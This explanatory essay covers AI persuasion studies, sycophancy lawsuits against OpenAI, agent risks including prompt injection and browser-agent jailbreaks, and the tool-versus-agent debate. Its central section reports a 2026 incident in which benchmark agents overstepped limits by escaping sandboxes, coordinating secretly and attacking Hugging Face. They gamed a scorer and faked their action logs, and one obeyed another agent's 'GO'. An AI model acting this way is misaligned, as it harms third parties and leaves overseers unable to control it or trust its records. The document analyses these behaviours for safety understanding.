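A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared chatbots with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All the conversations were in text.

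| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer outperformed debaters who had practised against it.

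Participants were poor at detecting false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

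Conversations with AI can also change what people do. In the same research, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Across its experiments, it found no evidence that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour, so a test of how well a model changes opinions may be a bad guide to what it can get people to do.

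These experiments measure a model's ability to persuade, and persuading someone to give to a children's charity is hardly harmful. The researchers chose which side the model argued for. In ordinary use, whoever writes the instructions makes that choice, within limits set by the company, which decides what positions its model will argue for.

### Flattery and delusion

A chatbot can also mislead people without anyone intending to persuade them. Suppose a man asks whether he should put his savings into a restaurant. One draft answer praises his plan, and another points out that the rent is higher than his expected takings. If raters prefer the praise six times out of ten, training makes praise more likely, because it uses only their preferences and not their reasons. Over many such comparisons, the model becomes more likely to agree with users when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

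In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The persuasion experiments showed a milder form of the same problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues had open models send whichever reply was most likely to change the participant's mind, persuasion rose by 2.3 points, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

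A little flattery from a chatbot only annoys most people, but it matters more to someone who believes that their neighbours are spying on them and needs to hear some doubt. If the chatbot agrees, the person may return with a stronger version of the belief, and the chatbot may agree with that too. Williams and Carroll's experiment with simulated users showed that training can make a model behave this way only towards susceptible people. A test on ordinary users could miss the problem, because most of them would see nothing wrong.

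Several US states allege that this is happening to real people. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, in what the Florida Attorney General's Office called the first lawsuit of its kind by a state. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

Their main charge is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT has at times discouraged teenagers from sharing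 personal information with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The protections include parental controls and reminders to take a break. The company told Levy that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. An average doesn't rebut the states' complaint, which concerns a minority who may use the chatbot very differently.

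The allegations may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that they may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has since reported that some of that version's protections do not work as intended.

A complaint is one side's account, and even a well-documented case cannot show how common such harm is. ChatGPT has so many users that some of them would have become delusional or suicidal even if they had never used it. To show that it raises the risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or follow users as their use changed. Chat logs can still show whether the chatbot agreed with a delusion or gave dangerous advice in a particular case.

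According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, the same complaints accuse OpenAI of releasing agents that hacked other companies, and a suit that California filed in November concerns models that acted without proper safeguards. This kind of harm is different because it doesn't depend on a user reading and believing what a model wrote.

### Learning

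Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' complaints also mention harm to critical thinking. People who can get an answer at once may never work it out themselves, and may then overestimate how much they know.

In the persuasion experiments, people were as likely to feel they had learned something from false claims as from true ones, so that feeling is a poor guide to whether they were accurately informed. It seems to depend more on the amount of information. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasive AI could still leave citizens better informed if its claims are more accurate than the political advocacy it replaces, but that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

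Participants in the biology trial had to use the answers they were given. Between the second and eighth weeks, the chatbot group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the models' limitations rather than the difficulty of the work, because both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

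### How far the reader limits the harm

In each of these cases, a person has to read the answer, accept it and act on it. In the biology trial, many participants had instructions but still failed at the lab work. In the persuasion experiments, people had agreed to take part, and the typical conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing about policy with a chatbot unprompted. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is, and getting people's attention is still difficult.

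The protection depends on the reader's judgement and intentions. It is hard for someone who believes a chatbot's flattery to check it, or for a student who has not learned the subject to spot a wrong answer. A reader who wants to do harm provides no check at all, so a few people with the wrong cryptographic method could matter more than millions of people with slightly altered opinions.

Scale also weakens this protection. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Suppose 300 million do, and one in 100,000 of them acts on a seriously harmful answer each week. That would be 3,000 people every week, even though the average user could expect to go more than 1,900 years without doing so. A fault in a popular model reaches all of its users at once, whereas a human adviser with bad judgement harms only their own clients. A correction can reach users just as quickly, as it did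 when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, but the company has to notice the fault first.

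## What risks are added when the same model can act?

A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. An agent's scaffold carries out the model's output directly, so no person checks it first unless a developer adds that step. An agent can also take thousands of steps on one instruction, read text written by strangers, and use its owner's accounts. Most of these differences increase risks that chatbots already pose, but a few create new ones.

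### No check between output and effect

Suppose an office manager asks a model to free up space on a shared drive, and the model picks a folder called "old" that holds last year's contracts. If the model is a chatbot, it recommends deleting the folder and the manager looks inside first, whereas an agent deletes the folder without that check. If the model picks the wrong folder one time in 50, and the manager would notice nine times out of ten, the same error rate destroys files once in 500 requests with the chatbot and once in 50 with the agent.

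Vague instructions cause trouble in the same way. In an example from Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, a user types "Plan my day efficiently", and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment and family events to make room for work. A chatbot would have printed a timetable, and the user would have seen what was missing. (The paper comes from the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, which both sell products in this area.)

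The missing check matters most for steps that nobody can undo. Developers can require approval only for these steps, but this requires listing them in advance, which is difficult. In the flight example, the scaffold requested approval for the payment but not for the cancellation, which did the harm.

An agent's speed makes it hard for a person to check every action. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, an hour of the agent's work takes six hours to review. In practice, people approve actions in batches, stop reading them closely, or leave the checking to an automatic guardrail.

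*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers had released hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the agents that people downloaded were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Some agents run on open models that anyone can download, so no company can monitor them or switch them off. Matias and Zhang were especially concerned by a demonstration in June 2026, in which researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

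### Small chances over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task, if every step has to succeed and failures are independent (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

The same calculation applies to rare harmful acts. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful act in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

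| Number of steps | Chance that every step succeeds, at 99% each | Chance of at least one harmful act, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 63% |

Independence means that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at the next. Real agents do not behave this way, and assuming independence can lead to overestimating or underestimating the risk of failure.

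Failures may come in clusters. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in 100, gets every step of that task wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. It still gets 99% of its steps right on average, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of the 37% it would complete if its errors were independent. Likewise, if one 1,000-step run in 1,000 is harmful throughout, the chance that a given run does harm is 0.1% instead of 63%. The average is still one harmful act per run, but clustering concentrates the harm in a single disastrous run instead of spreading it over many.

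An agent can also correct its own errors, as a programmer does by running tests. If it catches and fixes nine in ten, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. Self-correction helps only with steps the agent can undo.

The risk may also grow as a task goes on. Suppose the chance of a harmful act is 0.01% per step for the first 900 steps, then rises to 1% per step because the agent gets stuck and tries more drastic methods. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of harm is about 67%. A tester who stopped the run after 900 steps would have estimated the chance at about 9%.

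Finally, *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of agent safety, found that steps that were safe individually often added up to an unsafe result. For example, an agent might copy staff records into a folder to draw a chart, and later make the folder public to share the chart. A check that looked at one step at a time could approve both steps, even though together they expose the records.

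### Instructions from strangers

Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, emails and files, comes from people other than its user. The scaffold puts this text in the same input as the user's instructions, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions come from the user. If a web page contains an instruction to transfer money, the agent may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

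Chatbots that read web pages have the same weakness, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. Hostile text may cause a chatbot to write something misleading, but it may cause an agent to run unauthorised code, send private data to the attacker, or take some other irreversible step. The paper's example from real software is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

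The damage an injection does depends on what the agent can access. An attacker who takes over an agent does not need the victim's password, because the agent is already logged in. A payment made by the agent looks to the bank like one made by the customer. The risk of a leak is small unless the agent can both read private information and send messages. Users want both abilities in one assistant, since an assistant that can't read their email or reply to it is not much use.

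The step arithmetic is a poor guide here because attackers don't rely on random failures. An attacker can try different wordings on a copy of the model until one works, then put that wording on a page that many agents will read. If 200,000 agents read the page and one in 1,000 obeys, the attacker takes over 200 accounts.

### Do refusals carry over from chat?

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests did so in chat but followed them when controlling a browser. The study compared the models' responses as chatbots and as agents on 100 harmful tasks involving a web browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent running GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks, and one running o1-preview attempted 63.

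*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), also found that leading models of the time carried out openly malicious tasks as agents surprisingly often, even without a trick to bypass their training. This is probably because the models had learned to refuse mostly from conversations, while an agent's input consists largely of page contents and tool results. By the time the agent reaches a harmful step, the original request may also be far back in that input.

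Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 356 tasks with real tools inside a sealed environment. In some tasks the user was malicious. In others the user meant well, but a simulated colleague or customer tried to manipulate the agent, or the easiest way to do the job was unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49% of the tasks in which it got far enough to encounter the danger, and o3-mini did so in 73%.

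Another AI model produced those rates by reading each agent's reasoning and actions, counting attempts as well as completed harm. Scripts that checked only the computer's final state found harm in 32% of o3-mini's tasks, but for Claude Sonnet 4 they found it in 49%, the same as the AI judge. One possible explanation is that o3-mini often tried something unsafe and failed.

The agents also did less harm because they failed 35% to 49% of the tasks before reaching the dangerous part, for instance when they couldn't log in or download a file. Counting all 356 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in about 30%. A more capable agent with the same judgement would reach the dangerous part more often and do more harm.

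These results are weaker evidence about today's agents, which run on much newer models. The benchmark also tests only agents, so it does not show how much of the unsafe behaviour comes from using a model as an agent rather than as a chatbot. Kumar and colleagues did compare the two, but with models that are now more than two years old.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Instrumental goals are goals that are useful for reaching almost any other goal. For example, an agent told to finish a large calculation can finish sooner with access to more computers, and it will fail if somebody shuts it down first. It might therefore try to gain that access or avoid shutdown, even though no one asked it to and its training never rewarded either for its own sake.

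A restricted oracle could have the same goals as an agent, but it would have to persuade a person to help, whereas an agent with a command line and passwords may be able to get what it needs by itself. This is the main reason affordances and goal-directedness are more dangerous together than separately.

### Agents in groups

Companies increasingly split a job among several agents, for example by having one write code and another review it. The second agent should catch some of the first one's mistakes, but each may leave the checking to the other.

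Adding a second checker can let more errors through if each relies on the other. A careful agent that catches 90% of errors misses 10%. Two such agents, working independently, would miss only 1%. But if each catches only 60% because the other is there, together they miss 16%.

Agents can also cooperate in ways nobody intended. Ghosh and colleagues imagine two shopping assistants in the same marketplace that start recommending each other's vendors at their users' expense because of hidden incentives. The most serious agent incident of 2026 also involved agents that were supposed to work alone.

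### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, where it had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

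OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. No person had directed them to do any of this. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

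OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

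Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible, which the benchmark's creators had not intended. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read about the benchmark online and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes without attacking Hugging Face.

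Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as authorisation, much as an agent might obey an instruction on a web page. Others refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

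The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the record of their own actions by deliberately faking the result of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts examined. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that all the fakes they saw were small tests and easy to notice. The agents were usually trying to get past the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

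People were slow to understand what the agents were doing. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led the company to the agents, and it connected the two events the next day.

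METR's account also has limits. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or check the claims in OpenAI's report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. The two accounts still agree on the main events.

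### Why did the agents do it?

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio attributes the behaviour to how companies train their models. He notes that the people whose text a model imitates were pursuing goals of their own. He argues that after reinforcement learning, the model also keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, and selects actions likely to lead to them.

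If that is right, a good way to predict what an agent will do is to ask what a rational goal-seeker would do. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any goal, so a goal-seeker will tend to do all three. When several agents have overlapping goals, each benefits from communicating with the others. Bengio expects this behaviour to become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them.

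Some of OpenAI's findings fit this explanation well. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common, and training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. During the attack, some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group.

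Greenblatt describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs to give the other agents information about the scorer, which is evidence against a simple drive for self-preservation. This is consistent with Bengio's account if agents keep themselves running only as a means to an end, and stop when stopping serves that end better.

A competing explanation is that the test's design led to the attack. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had no safe way to stop and report that a task was impossible, and those that spent the most effort drove the attack. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with the software and instructions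 used for ChatGPT.

Much of what went wrong was also ordinary engineering failure. The sandboxes shared a service with undiscovered flaws, nobody passed on the early warnings, and the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere was not running on this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, disputes the company's view that the problem is mostly prosaic.

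These explanations mostly answer different questions. The flaws in the sandbox explain how the agents got out, and the missing monitors explain why nobody stopped them. Neither explains why hundreds of agents went on to attack another company after recognising that this was outside their task. Training, combined with pressure from the impossible tasks, seems to explain that better.

Ordinary work also contains impossible tasks, so the test set-up is less of an excuse than it may appear. An accountant's agent may have to reconcile books that don't balance because somebody stole the money. A hundredfold reduction may also leave many incidents if enough agents are running. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000, then 100,000 runs would still produce about 100 incidents. OpenAI names both causes. It is now strengthening its sandboxes and training its models to stop safely when a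 task is broken.

### How common are such incidents?

The best-known count of AI loss-of-control incidents comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in total. In some, agents ignored instructions or deceived their users. In one, an agent either forged an approval it needed or got around the requirement to have one.

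The observatory relies on what users post on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The count therefore depends on how many people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). The Hugging Face attack became public in the second half of July, which may have prompted more people to post. Nobody knows how many agent runs took place in either month, so the figures cannot show whether a typical agent became less safe. The observatory also found that the share of incidents with more serious consequences had grown. This is harder to explain by wider use alone, though people may also be most likely to post dramatic stories.

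Other evidence at least shows that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three cases from the summer, including one in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude manipulated people during a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted.

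*AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites the news site Axios as reporting that, by late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. The number of episodes is a poor measure of harm, since an "episode" may be anything from a model looking up an answer to a break-in. The number still drew regulators' interest, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to formally investigate both companies.

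### How much harm could they do now?

None of these incidents caused a catastrophe. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot".

OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and warns that people may then deliberately use them to carry out attacks. The lack of a catastrophe so far is therefore limited reassurance. If agents have done little damage partly because they cannot yet do more, that protection will weaken as models improve. In the OpenAgentSafety results, agents avoided some harm only because they failed before they could cause it.

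### New risks and larger ones

Qi and colleagues argue that agents amplify and extend risks that chatbots already have. Ghosh and colleagues instead divide the risks into those inherited from the model and those that emerge only when an agent uses tools and works with other agents. One way to sort the risks is to imagine a chatbot user who immediately carries out every recommendation without checking it. Any harm this user could cause is a larger version of a risk that a chatbot's answers already carry.

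Most of the risks would also exist if a user obediently carried out a chatbot's answers. That user would delete the contracts, buy the wrong ticket and compound an early mistake over 100 steps. If the chatbot had read a hostile web page, the user might send money to a criminal. Agents make all of this faster, cheaper and more frequent, sometimes enormously so, but the remedies are familiar, such as approval steps, spending limits and backups.

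The obedient user, however, would still know what they were doing, and could not spend several days breaking into another company without noticing. The risks that are new in kind depend on no person being aware of the action. They include agents gaining access that nobody gave them, coordinating through channels that nobody set up, and altering the records that people would use to discover what the agents had done. EchoLeak is a borderline case because hostile text is an old problem, but the theft did not require fooling a human reader.

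Oversight affects the two groups differently. Checking half of an agent's purchases will catch about half of the bad ones, but checking half of its records may catch nothing if the agent has learned to falsify them, as the agents in OpenAI's test had begun to do.

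## Why did developers turn answering systems into agents?

Researchers have long argued about whether advanced AI would need to act. The best-known exchange began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent, while he expected something closer to Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the user decide whether to take it.

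### A planner that shows its plan and stops

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and the other options that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always make the program display its plan instead of executing it. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software, so he considered the tool the natural default for advanced AI too.

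He also thought tools were much safer. He put the chance of disaster from an agent above 90%, even if a careful team gave it goals they believed to be harmless and 100 experts checked the reasoning. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct course. People can test a tool's plan before they rely on it.

One objection Karnofsky anticipated was that a tool might need new data to score its options, and collecting data is an action. He replied that the tool could work from the data it had and print a request for more. Once people had seen that certain requests were safe, they could let the program carry them out without review. This is sensible engineering, but each such permission also makes the tool more of an agent.

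Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so they would have to be stopped with security measures. That may be true, but it does not support his forecast that advanced AI would be tools.

### How much of the danger is in the planning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that the phrase "shows you a plan" leaves out the difficult parts. A program cannot score every possible action when the problem is hard, so it has to search selectively, and a search that finds better plans than people can must be very capable. His example was the Rubik's cube. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they did it by inventing new mathematics and programs. A planner that could outdo them would also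 have to invent programs. On this view, most of the danger exists before anyone decides whether to display the plan or execute it.

The display may also protect people less than it seems to. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user cannot tell by reading it whether the protein will work. Laboratory tests would help, but until they are done, the user has to trust the plan. A driver using Google Maps can at least see a road closure.

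In an earlier essay, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Yudkowsky had made the broader claim that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague, since existing programs search for good answers and then merely print them. He had a point. A route planner needs a target for its search, such as the shortest travel time, but its score does not depend on whether anybody drives the route.

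Yudkowsky was more convincing about ordinary software. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and computers reallocate memory without a person approving each change. People mostly notice the programs that show them options, so those programs seem more typical than they are.

### The tool that recommends an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a capable tool could find is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Suppose a company asks a very capable planning tool how to double its sales within its budget. A good plan uses everything the company owns, including the tool. The plan might make the tool an agent without this being stated openly, for example by having the company copy the software into another product, or by arranging for staff to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

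Having a tool stop after it proposes a plan does not limit what the plan contains. A reader's objection in the discussion below the post, that a tool told to do one limited thing and stop would stop, does not address this.

The argument works only if a planning system can include itself as a resource in its plans. Google Maps can only recommend routes, so it cannot suggest that the driver let software drive. A language model is not limited in this way. If a shop owner asks a chatbot how to deal with 500 customer emails a day, "give an AI agent access to the inbox" is a reasonable answer, even from a chatbot with no hidden motive. The shop owner still has to agree. In practice, developers thought of building agents without a tool suggesting it.

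### What an agent is worth

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern expected agents to outcompete systems that only answer questions, partly for economic reasons. People want a result, and an answer is only a means to it. An agent also removes the need for a person to approve each step, which is the slowest part of many processes.

The essay explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it becomes faster. If a person's work takes a share *h* of the total time, and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster.

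| Person's share of the original time | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

As an AI gets faster, waiting for a person to approve its actions takes up a larger share of the total time, so each increase in speed strengthens the case for removing the approval step. A business might even accept somewhat worse decisions from an agent that makes them fast enough.

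The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

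Chess suits this argument unusually well because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result. But consulting a person is worth some delay when they have information the system lacks, as in the flight example, where only the traveller knew that she needed her return seat. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

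### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at answering questions, because a system learns and reasons more efficiently when it can choose what to do next.

The advantage of letting a system act is easiest to see when it chooses its own data. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature at which a compound breaks down, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If she has to fix all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000. If she can choose each test after seeing the previous result, she can try 500 first, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range until she finds the answer in ten tests. Gwern cites a survey by Settles (2010), which reports that for simple problems of this kind, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

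A machine-learning system can learn faster if it chooses which examples to study next. For instance, an image classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat gains little from another dog picture, so it learns faster if it can request pictures of cats. During training, a program can also choose how large a correction to make after each error, and it can search for better designs for the network itself.

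A system can also choose how to use its computation. Attention, a mechanism in modern language models, gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the output. Other designs let a network compute for longer on hard problems than on easy ones. Gwern counts both as actions.

The last kind of choice is to run experiments. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions found in no human game. A record of a robot arm's random movements may not contain one successful grip, so a program that learns only from the record has no success to imitate. If the program can try a movement, see how close it came and adjust, it will eventually succeed.

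Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only write answers, in which case it is a tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only the best performance an agent could reach, and a system with more options has more ways to go wrong. OpenAI's agents would have done less harm in July if they had only been able to write answers.

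Much of the force of Gwern's argument depends on using "action" very broadly. A program that decides which part of a photograph to examine makes a choice, but it doesn't affect anything outside the computer, and neither did AlphaGo's practice games. Most of Gwern's examples therefore show that a system gains from making choices during training and computation, not that it needs to be able to act outside the computer, such as by sending email. A system can make those choices while its only output is an answer.

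Physical experiments are different because someone has to carry them out. A tool could print an experiment for a chemist to run, as Karnofsky proposed. This adds little delay for ten tests, but if a problem needs 10,000, each depending on the last, the chemist is the slowest part of the process. Gwern's second argument then reduces to his first, that waiting for humans makes tools slower than agents.

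His examples are better evidence about goal-directedness. AlphaGo improved because its training rewarded winning, which led it to choose moves for their results. If the same kind of training produces the best question-answering systems, those systems may acquire goals even without tools.

### The case for the other side

In *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people had imagined advanced AI as a single mind because they were reasoning from human beings. AI companies, however, produce systems that perform tasks, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. If such systems eventually cover every task, including developing new systems, together they would be as capable as any general-purpose agent. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Drexler allowed for agents, but in a talk at EA Global (2018) he said that they "are not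 central, they are products".

In a reply to Gwern's essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that people would build agents and did not think a person must approve everything. But he argued that most of a system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a large, fixed body of data. He described the pretrained model behind GPT-3.5 as supplying most of the ability, with a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot. He estimated that pretraining accounts for 99.9% of the computation.

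That describes GPT-3.5 well, though the share of computation used by one kind of training doesn't show how much ability it adds. Learning from human games made AlphaGo strong, and self-play made it better than any human. OpenAI credits both kinds of training for its newer models. Its announcement of a 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

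Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* disputed the economic argument. If an oracle is too weak, he wrote, people can ask it how to build a stronger oracle or a safe agent. He accepted that agents might outcompete oracles, but noted that an unrestrained agent would outcompete a restrained one in the same way. Whatever safe design researchers find, he argued, somebody will have a reason to build a more powerful and less safe one. At some stage people will have to agree not to build the less safe system, and Byrnes thought they might as well do so at the oracle stage.

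This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses oracles as uncompetitive while hoping for cautious agents, but it is not a prediction that people will agree. Byrnes also assumed, without argument, that researchers could build an honest oracle. In 2022 he wrote in a note added to the post that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

### What happened instead

Language models became general before they became agents, which neither side of the debate had expected. By learning to predict text, one model became able to translate, write code, explain medical terms and discuss history. It took no actions during that training, although many people on Yudkowsky's side had expected such general ability to require agency.

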